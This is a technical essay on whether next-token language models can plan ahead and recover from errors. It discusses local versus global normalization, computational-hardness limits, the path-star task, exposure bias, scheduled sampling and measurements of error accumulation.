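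The recovered score contains no new information, so it doesn't give overseers the error signal they want. The immediate scores along a response add up to the response's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the total ranks the two solutions to the hall problem exactly as their ordinary probabilities do.

An overseer also can't simply read a trained model's soft values off its logits to measure how well things are going. Adding the same constant to every logit shifts the soft value but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine the logits' overall level. Blondel and colleagues therefore subtract the average from each model's logits before comparing two models.

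### The same optimum

Besides the bijection, which relates what global and local models can express, Blondel and colleagues prove a result about training. When both kinds of model are trained to maximize the probability of the same responses to the same prompts, they have the same minimum loss, and the mapping turns the best global model into the best local one. Training the local model directly avoids the computationally demanding conversion, because the best local model's logits already include the soft values. Teacher forcing is part of this result because the local model's denominators depend on the response, so maximizing the probability of a training response means evaluating each softmax at the true prefix.

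The optimal model reproduces the distribution of the training text exactly, including its mistakes. If 4 percent of the people who wrote out the hall problem put down 127, the best local model and the best global model both give that answer a probability of 4 percent. A soft value learned from text measures how probable the possible continuations are in that text, so it can be high even after a common error.

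A model that misses the optimum comes with a guarantee, though a loose one. Let $q^*$ be the exact logits that match a given global model and $q$ the logits of the actual local model. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{local}}, p_{\text{global}}) \le 2T \max_{s, y} |q^*(s, y) - q(s, y)|$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left is the average logarithm of the local model's probability divided by the global model's, taken over responses from the local model. If no logit is off by more than 0.01, the bound for a 500-token response is 10. At that bound, typical responses could be about 22,000 times more probable in the local model than in the global one. The real divergence may be far smaller than the bound, because the maximum is over every possible prefix, including ones that almost never occur.

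To test the theory, Blondel and colleagues trained models small enough for exact calculation. One setting had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and responses of length 4 (4,096 possible sequences), and the other had 4 tokens and length 8 (65,536). The global models were transformers that read the sequence in both directions and produced a single score, while the local models were transformers that read only from left to right. Their losses stayed close throughout training and ended equal, even for networks with 3,633 parameters, too few to store a separate probability for every sequence. The local logits also came to match those that the mapping derives from the global model, except when the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one sequence. In that case, the two models' probabilities converged but their logits did not.

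These experiments confirm the algebra, but they are a weak test of whether language models look ahead in practice. The researchers computed the loss over every possible sequence, so the models never had to generalize to unseen text. The target probabilities also came from standard formulas and random numbers rather than from tasks like proofs or travel plans, where the ending has to fit the beginning.

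The theorem assumes unrestricted functions, which amounts to a table with a separate entry for every prefix. A large enough transformer can approximate such a table to any desired accuracy, but it may have to be very large. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a burden on the next-token model. A global scorer evaluates a finished response, while a next-token model has to score the current token and also compute a summary of all possible futures from the past alone. In a plain-language summary for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, they write that a model which learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response in advance, a claim that depends on the prediction being perfect.

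### Futures that are too hard to add up

For some kinds of text, perfection is out of reach for any next-token model of reasonable size. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove this with texts that consist of a logical formula followed by a solution to it. One of their formulas is

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

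The formula requires at least one of $A_1$ true, $A_2$ false or $A_3$ true, and at least one of $A_1$ true or $A_4$ false. A solution is a string of digits such as 1101, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A global model for these texts is easy to build. It checks the solution against the formula and gives the text a score of zero if the check fails, and otherwise a positive score that depends only on the text's length. All solutions to a formula are then equally probable.

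A next-token model of the same texts has to give a probability for the first digit as soon as it has read the formula. If $A_1$ is true, both requirements hold whatever the other three variables are, so there are 8 solutions. If $A_1$ is false, $A_4$ has to be false and three of the four combinations of $A_2$ and $A_3$ work, so there are 3. The first digit should therefore be 1 with probability 8/11, and the soft values of the two possible first digits differ by log 8 − log 3. Counting solutions is easy with four variables, but with 300 there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ strings of digits to consider, and nobody knows a counting method that is fast for every formula.

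Lin and colleagues show that this difficulty is unavoidable by connecting it to satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula has any solution. SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check. We can add a new variable to the front of any formula and require that either the new variable is false or the original formula holds. The new formula always has a solution, since the new variable can be false, but it has a solution beginning with 1 (true) exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. A model that gives the right probability of a 1 as the first digit would therefore solve SAT, because that probability is positive if the original formula has a solution and zero if it doesn't.

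Lin and colleagues prove another theorem that does not rely on probabilities of exactly zero, which a softmax never outputs. For some easily scored texts, no compact next-token model can get even the nonzero probabilities right to within a constant factor, however large the factor. "Compact" means that the parameter count and computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text.

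Another of their theorems concerns how models rank texts, so it bears directly on scoring errors. If a compact next-token model gives every valid text a positive probability, and also gives some invalid text a positive probability, then it ranks some valid text, not vastly longer, no higher than the invalid one. For such a model, no single probability threshold can separate valid texts from invalid ones. The theorem doesn't show that the model ranks a wrong solution above a right one for the same formula, because the two texts may contain different formulas.

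The paper sorts models by which convenience they give up in return for more expressive power:

| Kind of model | Compact? | Fast to score a text? | Fast to sample from? | Sets of valid texts it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | some of those that are fast to check |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | all of those that are fast to check |
| Autoregressive with hidden text | yes | no | yes | all of those that are fast to check with the help of a hint |
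| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any |

This is the best theoretical support for premise 5, the claim that a whole-sequence score would register errors that next-token models miss. But the theorem is about the hardest cases as texts grow longer, and Lin and colleagues don't know whether it applies to most sets of texts that are fast to check. The hall problem is not one of those hardest cases, since adding 72 and 45 requires no sum over $10^{90}$ futures. In their pilot experiments, energy-based models trained on ordinary text predicted new text worse than comparable local models did. They list several possible reasons, including a training method that avoids the global sum but uses the data less efficiently.

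The difficulty also lies entirely in predicting whether a solution will work. Once a faulty solution is in the prefix, checking it takes a single pass through the formula, and the proof doesn't rule out a next-token model writing "this solution fails" after it. A compact model can therefore be unable to assign the error the correct probability beforehand but still be able to report it afterward.

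### Which assumption the proof needs

Lin and colleagues prove these theorems assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are fast to check. P/poly is the class of problems that a fast program can solve if it also receives an "advice string" for each input length. The advice may be arbitrarily hard to find, but its size must be polynomial in the input length. Trained parameters fit this description well, because they may take months of computing to find and then stay fixed while the model runs. The theorems therefore apply however much data and computing power go into training. The assumption is stronger than the better-known P ≠ NP, but most complexity theorists believe it. If it were false, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly general complexity classes, would collapse to its second level.

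Assumptions about hardness can fall, and a famous one about this very problem fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each requirement involves three variables. It said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for $n$ variables, with some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI published a faster algorithm, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time for $m$ requirements:

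$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute ETH. A polynomial algorithm would need an exponent that grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$, and this one grows much faster. Lin and colleagues' assumption concerns polynomial bounds, so this result does not affect their theorems.

ETH implied that the time needed to compute exact next-token probabilities for such texts must grow exponentially. The refutation removes that claim, because both OpenAI's algorithm and the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) count the solutions to a formula as well as deciding whether one exists. Those counts are the 8 and the 3 in the example above. No language model will benefit from this soon. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on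 every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and requirements, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

### What reasoning text changes

A model can overcome this limit and still predict one token at a time. Lin and colleagues prove that a model gains considerable power if it first writes "latent" text, which doesn't count as part of the output. For example, it can write down a string of digits and then produce a formula that those digits solve. Such a model can produce any satisfiable formula and no unsatisfiable one, which a compact model can't do without latent text. Latent text that follows the output adds nothing, because the model has already chosen every output token without it.

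Current chatbots do something similar when they reason before they answer, but their task is harder because the user has already supplied the formula. Reasoning text gives the model room to try one solution, check it, and try another before it commits to a first digit. Under the same assumption, reasoning of polynomial length can't solve every formula, though reasoning of unlimited length can, by working through all the possibilities. Most questions people ask need much less reasoning. For the hall problem, one extra line that checks the addition would be enough.

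However, reasoning text makes one kind of error signal harder to get. The probability of an answer becomes a sum over all the reasoning texts that could have led to it, which is why the table lists such models as slow to score. An overseer can easily compute the answer's probability given the one reasoning text the model wrote, but that mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning. For example, "23 guests" is a very likely answer after the incorrect sum "72 + 45 = 127".

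### A route that training fails to teach

Training may also fail to teach a model to work out what comes later in a sequence, even when this is easy to compute. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their "path-star" graph has a central node from which several paths run outward without branching or meeting. The prompt lists all pairs of neighboring nodes, then names the central node and a destination at the end of one path. The model has to write out the nodes along that path. The only real decision is which path to take, and a simple way to make it is to trace the path back from the destination to the center.

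Teacher forcing makes it harder for the model to learn to trace a line backward from the destination. When the model predicts the third station, the true second station is already in the prefix, so the model only has to find that station in the list and copy its outer neighbor. The same trick works for every later station. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the trick, it learns nothing more about the destination from predicting later stations. It would have to learn to trace backward entirely from feedback on one token, the first station after the center. *Looking beyond the next token* summarizes this argument and attributes the failure to the lack of feedback.

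In the experiments, both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network that keeps a running memory as it reads text, failed completely on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. A model that has learned only the trick can only guess the line, so with five lines it is right one time in five.

In Blondel and colleagues' terms, all five first stations have the same immediate score because each is a neighbor of the center. Their soft values differ because only one has a continuation that reaches the destination. The model has learned the immediate scores but not the soft values.

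Such a model also makes an error that scoring can't detect. It gives each of the five first stations a probability of about 0.2 and then follows whichever line it is on with near certainty. If it follows the list to the end, the right route and the four wrong ones all have the same probability. Premise 4 is therefore correct about this model, at least for scoring. The cause is what the model failed to learn, since a softmax with better logits would have given the routes different probabilities at the first step.

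Bachmann and Nagarajan use the task to correct LeCun's argument about compounding errors. LeCun assumes a model that predicts each token well but occasionally slips, and they point out that a program wrapped around such a model could check its output, back up and try again. On path-star graphs, the prediction itself is bad, so in their view no wrapper can extract a plan. That seems too strong for this task, because a wrapper that rejects any route with the wrong last station would soon find the right one among five by trial and error. Their point would hold for a long series of such decisions, where trial and error would become impractical.

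### An optimum that is hard to reach

Blondel and colleagues reply that the failure comes from the difficulty of reaching the minimum of the next-token loss, not from the objective itself. A model at that minimum would have the soft values in its logits and would choose the right line, so a model that guesses has not reached it. They cite *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) as evidence that misleading shortcuts and weak supervision cause the failure, rather than a built-in inability.

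The two papers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that for any distribution, some next-token predictor fits it. They describe the chain-rule argument before criticizing it, and their criticism is about which predictor training finds. Blondel and colleagues state that their theorem does not account for optimization errors. They call an objective sound if its minimum is right, while Bachmann and Nagarajan want ordinary training to be able to reach that minimum. The second standard is the useful one for someone who has to supervise the resulting model.

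Experiments with other objectives support the view that the information is learnable. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried "teacherless" training, in which the model has to predict the whole route without seeing any of the true stations along it, so it can't use the Clever Hans trick of copying from them. This solved the task in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* notes that it did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports a reliable solution using an objective that doesn't tie the model to left-to-right order. Training then includes predicting stations far ahead and far back along the route, and predicting an earlier station from a later one trains the backward tracing that the task requires.

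Other researchers have kept left-to-right writing but let the model look ahead explicitly. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), a simple language model drafts several continuations, and a transformer attends to these drafts before it predicts the next word. This transformer beat ordinary transformers with more parameters on several tasks. The drafts are a small sample of the futures that a soft value would sum over.

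A newer method, by a team at Apple that includes Bachmann, looks ahead inside the network. At chosen points, the model in *Thinking into the Future* pauses before writing a token and feeds its own hidden state back in as if it were the next piece of text, repeating this for a set number of steps. Training compares each step with the true token at the corresponding future position. Each step can use information from both earlier and later steps, so what the network computes about a later position can change its choice for the next token. The paper illustrates this with a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. A later cell can only hold 3, so the first must hold 1.

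The researchers compared this with standard next-token training and with a "pause" model that receives the same number of extra tokens but no instruction to predict the future with them. ProsQA is a set of questions that require several steps of logical inference. The numbers are percentages correct:

| Task | Standard | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
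| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

On the large Sudoku, pause tokens alone don't improve accuracy, while lookahead nearly triples it. Part of that gain may come from additional computation, because feeding hidden states back in takes several sequential passes through the network and pause tokens don't. The improvement on mazes is small, and 35.5 percent is still a poor score for Sudoku. The model with lookahead still writes one token at a time through the same kind of softmax as the standard model. Logical Intelligence used Sudoku as evidence for a structural limit that more computing power could not remove, but here different training and more computation improved accuracy substantially while keeping the local normalization.

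## Exposure bias: training on prefixes the model did not write

According to premise 3, a model sees only sound prefixes during training. This premise relies on exposure bias, the mismatch between the human-written prefixes a model is trained on under teacher forcing and the partly self-written prefixes it continues in use. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) use this name in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* because training exposes the model only to real text, never to its own predictions.

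To define it exactly, let $\ell(s)$ be the model's error after a prefix $s$, for example the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's. Teacher forcing minimizes the average on the left, while users experience the one on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}\,[\ell(s)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{model}}\,[\ell(s)]$$

The two averages differ only in who wrote $s$. Exposure bias is this difference in prefixes, together with any extra error it causes.

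Label bias, by contrast, comes from the way a model normalizes its scores, and a model can have either problem without the other. Suppose the tagger that labels "a b c" and "a b e" word by word first tags sentences by itself, and we then train it on the right next tag after its own earlier tags, including the wrong ones. Its training prefixes would then be the ones it produces in use, so it would have no exposure bias. But the probabilities of the two correct taggings still couldn't add up to more than 1, because the proof depends only on the softmax and the order in which the words arrive.

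Exposure bias can also occur without label bias. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions a self-driving car that learns to steer by copying a driver and slowly drifts off the road. If the program only outputs a steering angle, there are no probabilities to normalize and so no label bias. The car drifts because the driver stayed in the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. Switching a model to global normalization therefore doesn't fix exposure bias unless its training also includes the kind of faulty text it will encounter.

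### Practicing on its own words

An obvious remedy is to train the model partly on its own output. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) does this by choosing at random, before each prediction, whether the previous token is the true one or one the model has just produced. Nearly all the tokens are true early in training, because an untrained model would produce gibberish, and their share then falls along an S-shaped curve.

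They tested this on captioning photographs and parsing sentences. They scored the captions with BLEU and the parses with F1, which measures agreement with the correct parse on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Previous token during training | Captions (BLEU) | Parsing (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true one | 28.8 | 86.54 |
| Scheduled mixture of true and model-written | 30.6 | 88.08 |
| Scheduled mixture of true and random | 29.2 | not reported |
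| Always model-written | 11.2 | often not valid parses |

The method helped on both tasks, and the team used it to win a 2015 captioning competition. But random words alone produced 0.4 points of the 1.8-point gain in captioning, so part of the benefit may come from training with noise rather than practice on the model's own mistakes. For parsing, Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method reduced the mismatch or just kept the model from memorizing a small training set.

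Scheduled sampling also became slower than ordinary training when transformers replaced recurrent networks. Bengio and colleagues found that the two took about as long, but their recurrent networks read one token after another anyway. A transformer under teacher forcing can process all positions of a text at once, because the whole text is available from the start. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that scheduled sampling is inherently sequential, since the model must produce each token before it can choose the next.

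A deeper problem is that the target stays the same when the prefix changes. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the training sentence is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this problem remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. The proof uses texts of two symbols. For an example, suppose that half of all training texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles", with each word a token. If the model produces "New" while the training text is "Los Angeles", scheduled sampling keeps "New" in the prefix and trains the model to predict "Angeles". Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of keeping the true first word. A model that has learned to open with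 each city equally often then minimizes its loss with

$$p(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) = \epsilon \times 1 + (1 - \epsilon) \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.5$ this is 0.75, so a quarter of the texts that begin with "New" continue with "Angeles". For $\epsilon = 0$ the two possible second words are equally likely. Statisticians call such an objective improper, because the true distribution doesn't minimize it. In the extreme case, the model that minimizes the objective learns which words are common at each position and ignores the prefix. Huszár concedes that such a model might recover from mistakes more easily, and suggests that the captioning model did well partly because its training stopped before it reached this optimum.

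Ranzato and colleagues avoid the wrong targets by rewarding the finished text instead of setting a target for each word the model writes. Their method, MIXER, begins with teacher forcing and gradually lets the model write more of the text itself. A reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE makes texts with high rewards, such as high BLEU scores, more probable. MIXER has to start with teacher forcing because a model that picks random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would almost never earn a useful reward. With greedy search, MIXER outperformed teacher-forced models on summarization, translation and captioning. Like later methods that train on sampled sequences, it changes the goal from imitating human text to earning a high score.

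### Multiplying small risks

Suppose a model writes out a long addition in 142 tokens, each of which has only one correct value. Given the correct tokens so far, it gives the next correct token a probability of 0.99. Its average training loss is about 0.01, which looks nearly perfect, but the probability that it writes the whole addition correctly is

$$0.99^{142} \approx 0.24$$

This is LeCun's formula $(1-e)^n$ with $e = 0.01$ and $n = 142$. Exposure bias plays no part in the calculation, because until the first wrong token the model's prefix is identical to the correct text, as in training. Exposure bias can only affect what happens after that, and it is a possible reason for LeCun's other assumption, that the model never undoes an error.

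That assumption greatly affects the result. If the model still made errors at the same rate but repaired half of them, the probability of a correct result would be $0.995^{142}$, or 49 percent. If it repaired nine in ten, the probability would be 87 percent.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors are neither uniform nor independent. They divide the tokens of a text into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a remainder that grammar and context largely determine:

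$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

In one study, about 9 percent of tokens depended on distant context. If only those tokens carry a risk of error, and each has an independent 1 percent risk, a 500-token answer has 45 risky tokens and is correct 64 percent of the time. If all 500 tokens carried that risk, the answer would be correct less than 1 percent of the time.

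But most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors overall. In the long addition, the expected number of wrong tokens is 1.42. Concentrating the same expected number of errors in 13 key tokens raises the risk of each to about 11 percent, and the probability of a correct result falls slightly, from 24 to 22 percent. If key tokens remain a constant share of the text, the probability of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length. At 5,000 tokens, 450 would be key tokens, and the answer would be correct about 1 percent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore need the further hypothesis that $k$ grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates on one benchmark, and that their decay curves are arguments rather than fits to data.

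Their objection to the independence assumption is stronger. Later tokens can follow consistently from one wrong key token, as 23 followed from 127 in the hall problem. Errors then cluster in some answers, so more answers are entirely correct than the average error rate suggests. Many errors, such as an awkward synonym, are also harmless. The formula gives the probability of avoiding every error, which matters for an addition but much less for an essay that could be good in many different wordings.

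### What imitation learning predicts

Researchers in robotics had studied the same mismatch for years. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert's decisions. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains it to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behavior cloning applied to text. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the decision, and adding the token creates the next situation.

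The best-known result in this field is a worst case that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed in 2010. Suppose a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's route, and that every step after its first error is also bad. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps can then grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$, as long as $T\epsilon$ is small. For 142 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, a learner that recovers after each error makes 1.4 bad steps on average, and one that never recovers makes about 67.

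Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain that a task with only three possible situations can produce this worst case. They also show the limits of the older analysis, which counts how often the learner disagrees with the expert at single steps. Language models instead train on the log-probabilities of the true tokens, which add up to the log-probability of the whole text. Teacher forcing therefore fits the distribution of complete texts, even though it computes its loss one token at a time.

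Rohatgi and colleagues restate the resulting guarantee for language models. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, $n$ the number of training texts and $\delta$ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The Hellinger distance $D_H$, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, then satisfies

$$D_H^2(p_{\text{model}}, p_{\text{expert}}) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

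If a grader gives each complete answer a mark between 0 and 1, the model's average mark is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. The answer's length doesn't appear in the bound, so longer answers need not accumulate more error.

The guarantee has three conditions. First, the set $\Pi$ must contain a model that matches the expert exactly. Second, the total reward must have a fixed range, as a pass-or-fail mark does. If each step can earn a separate point, the possible loss of reward grows with length again, and it can grow quadratically for experts whose decisions are partly random, as human writers' are. Third, the complexity of $\Pi$ must not grow with the length of the text. Language models use the same network at every position, which helps meet this condition.

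Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training models to copy an expert at a simulated walking task and an Atari game. Performance relative to the expert stayed the same or improved as the tasks got longer. Length made little difference in simplified experiments with text, though the researchers describe those results as more nuanced.

The bound helps explain the effect of length, but it is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a real model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the formula guarantees a drop of less than 0.1 in the average mark only with more than two trillion training texts.

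### When no available model fits

The condition on $\Pi$ is the most likely to fail. A small model that learns from a large one usually can't match it exactly, and no compact next-token model can match the distribution of formulas and solutions in the previous section. Rohatgi and colleagues call this misspecification and show that it brings error accumulation back. In their example, the best available model is within a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$ of the expert, but next-token training chooses one whose squared distance is at least proportional to $\epsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the length of the text, until this lower bound levels off at a constant. With $\epsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and 1,000 tokens, the lower bound is about 0.1 times the constant of proportionality.

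A rough explanation is that the log loss adds up over a text. If no available model can imitate a rare kind of text, longer texts of that kind add more loss, and training may sacrifice accuracy on ordinary texts to reduce it. Huszár made a related argument in 2015, that teacher forcing penalizes a model heavily for giving real text too little probability, but much less for giving some probability to text that nobody would write. A model that can't fit everything therefore spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces nonsense. On this account, strange output can come from the model's limits and its loss function, and training it on different prefixes may not help.

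Similarly, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a model trained on any objective that sums a loss over steps can do worse than the best available model by a factor proportional to $H$. This includes online imitation learning, in which an expert shows the learner what to do in situations the learner has created. So training a model on prefixes it wrote, even with correct targets, doesn't remove this limit.

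The training data contain enough information to avoid it. A statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator loses only a constant factor, whatever the length, but it is impractical because it requires solving a nested optimization problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than next-token training for a simplified language model, a softmax over fixed features. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor from $H$ to about $H/K$ for any constant $K$, but the computing time rises with $K$.

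### How large is the effect?

Theory allows error to grow with the length of a text, with its square, or not at all, so only measurements can settle how serious exposure bias is. Arora and colleagues proposed one. Let $R(l)$ be a model's total error over the first $l$ tokens when it writes the prefixes itself, and $\epsilon(l)$ its average error per token when a reference model, the "oracle", writes them. The excess accumulated error is

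$$\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

If a model's error over 100 tokens is 20 on the oracle's prefixes and 26 on its own prefixes, the excess error is 30 percent, compared with zero if there were no exposure bias.

They measured this for the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The oracle was a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and continued them up to a length of 512 tokens. The repetition score is the share of four-token phrases that repeat.

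| How the next token is chosen | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, five candidates | 69.7% | 0.81 |
| Greedy (most probable token) | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the most probable tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Sampling with extra randomness | 24.8% | 0.16 |
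| Human text | – | 0.03 |

Greedy search got stuck in loops, repeating that the British and the Americans had broken a naval blockade on 23 December. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, doesn't measure this failure because it is computed on human-written prefixes. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on the oracle's prefixes, but only 0.40 on the model's own.

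Arora and colleagues describe the error as growing nearly quadratically, but their numbers are far below the quadratic worst case. At 512 tokens, that bound allows 512 times the error of a model without exposure bias, while the highest figure in the table is 1.7 times. The rows for greedy and beam search also combine exposure bias with the effect of favoring probable tokens. Even a perfect predictor of human text would produce unusual text if it always chose the most probable token, since people don't write that way. Plain sampling is a fairer test of training, and its excess error was 39 percent. The choice of oracle may account for some of that, because GPT-2 was trained on general web pages while the oracle had extra training on Wikipedia.

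He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had found a much smaller effect. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia either a real prefix or one it had written, and compared the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, real prefixes should lead to clearly better text, and the advantage should grow with prefix length. On automatic measures of quality, the advantage was about 1 percent and didn't grow between 20 and 60 tokens. Human raters, who scored quality from 0 to 5, gave continuations of 60-token prefixes 3.61 when the prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. For consistency with the prefix, the gap was about 3 percent.

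The team also ran a test closer to Arora and colleagues'. They treated one model as the source of all true text, trained a smaller model on its output, and compared the smaller model's next-token probabilities with the true ones. The smaller model's error was 1 to 3 percent higher after prefixes it had written than after true prefixes. It was almost 90 percent higher after true prefixes with the words shuffled, so the test could detect a large mismatch. When the model kept writing after a shuffled prefix, the effect of the shuffling shrank as the text went on, which the team calls self-recovery.

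Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 3 and 39 percent. He and colleagues used shorter texts, a model trained directly on the text of its reference source, and an error measure with an upper limit. Arora and colleagues' measure has no such limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate it.

Self-recovery also means only that a model returns to writing normal text, so a model can recover without correcting its mistake. After "72 + 45 = 127", for example, the line "150 − 127 = 23" would count as normal text, although it uses the wrong sum. He and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that a model could easily pass their tests by ignoring its prefix. Huszár showed that scheduled sampling pushes models toward this behavior.

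Two papers from February 2026 apply the excess-error measure to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" that also serves as the oracle. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies students that answer questions about images. After ordinary fine-tuning or distillation, the excess rose quickly and then settled at about 30 percent. A stable percentage means total error grows in proportion to length, not to its square.

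Chen and colleagues' own method kept the excess between −10 and 10 percent. At each position in a training text, the student proposes four next tokens, and training matches its prediction after each of them to the teacher's. This avoids Huszár's problem because the target is the teacher's prediction after the student's token rather than the next word of the original text. Only the last token of each prefix comes from the student, yet that was enough to remove most of the effect. A rival method in which students write entire responses took almost twice as long to train and scored below ordinary distillation on average. Chen and colleagues suspect that the students' responses contained too many wrong answers.

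*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the excess without any self-written text by training students to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. The results fit the theory that a closer imitator has less exposure bias, since its own prefixes look more like the ones it trained on. All of these measurements use small models and take another model's predictions as the truth. They don't show how often one wrong step in a proof leads to more in today's largest models, and measuring that requires separate experiments.

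### Would an ideal predictor notice a slip?

Premise 3 also requires the training prefixes to be free of mistakes. They can contain the author's mistakes, even though they are usually called "ground truth", because the "true" next token is only the one the author wrote.

Imagine 1,000 people who write out the hall problem. Forty of them write 72 + 45 = 127. Ten of the forty notice and add "no, 117", while the other thirty carry on to 23 guests. Among the 960 who write 117, one person wrongly changes a correct sum. An ideal predictor of this text reproduces these proportions:

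| Sum in the prefix | Probability that a retraction follows |
|---|---|
| 127 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| 117 | 1/960 ≈ 0.001 |

The two prefixes differ in one token, but a retraction is 240 times as likely after the wrong sum. To produce both probabilities, the predictor needs an internal state that distinguishes the wrong sum from the right one. It could memorize a single sum, but to tell right from wrong in sums it has never seen, it would have to check the arithmetic. Next-token training therefore rewards a model for representing errors whenever they affect what people write next, as they often do, for instance in forum replies, teachers' comments and records of code fixes.

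This ideal predictor would have no exposure bias. As He and colleagues point out, teacher forcing minimizes the divergence between real text and the text the model would generate. If the divergence reaches zero, the model's own prefixes have the same distribution as human ones. Exposure bias therefore comes from an imperfect fit rather than from the objective.

The ideal predictor can recognize an error without correcting it. It continues to 23 guests three times out of four because people did. It might also assign a higher probability to further errors after the first, since a writer who adds 72 and 45 incorrectly is probably careless elsewhere too. Some snowballing of errors would then result from accurate prediction rather than from unfamiliar prefixes.

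Real training text also gives a model less help than this example does. Authors delete most of their errors before publishing, so the corrections disappear too. A language model can also make mistakes no person would make, and human text contains no direct example of what should follow them. The model then has to generalize from the errors people do make.

### The case that models learn to trust themselves

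Critics of teacher forcing conclude instead that, because a bad prediction never affects later ones during training, the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In effect, it learns to treat the text so far, including its own output, as correct. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, make this argument about supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model already trained on general text is trained on example responses. They argue that because fine-tuning treats every example as the work of an expert, it signals that all earlier steps are correct, and "the model never learns to recover from failure". They want training to give more weight to tokens that correct a faulty line of reasoning.

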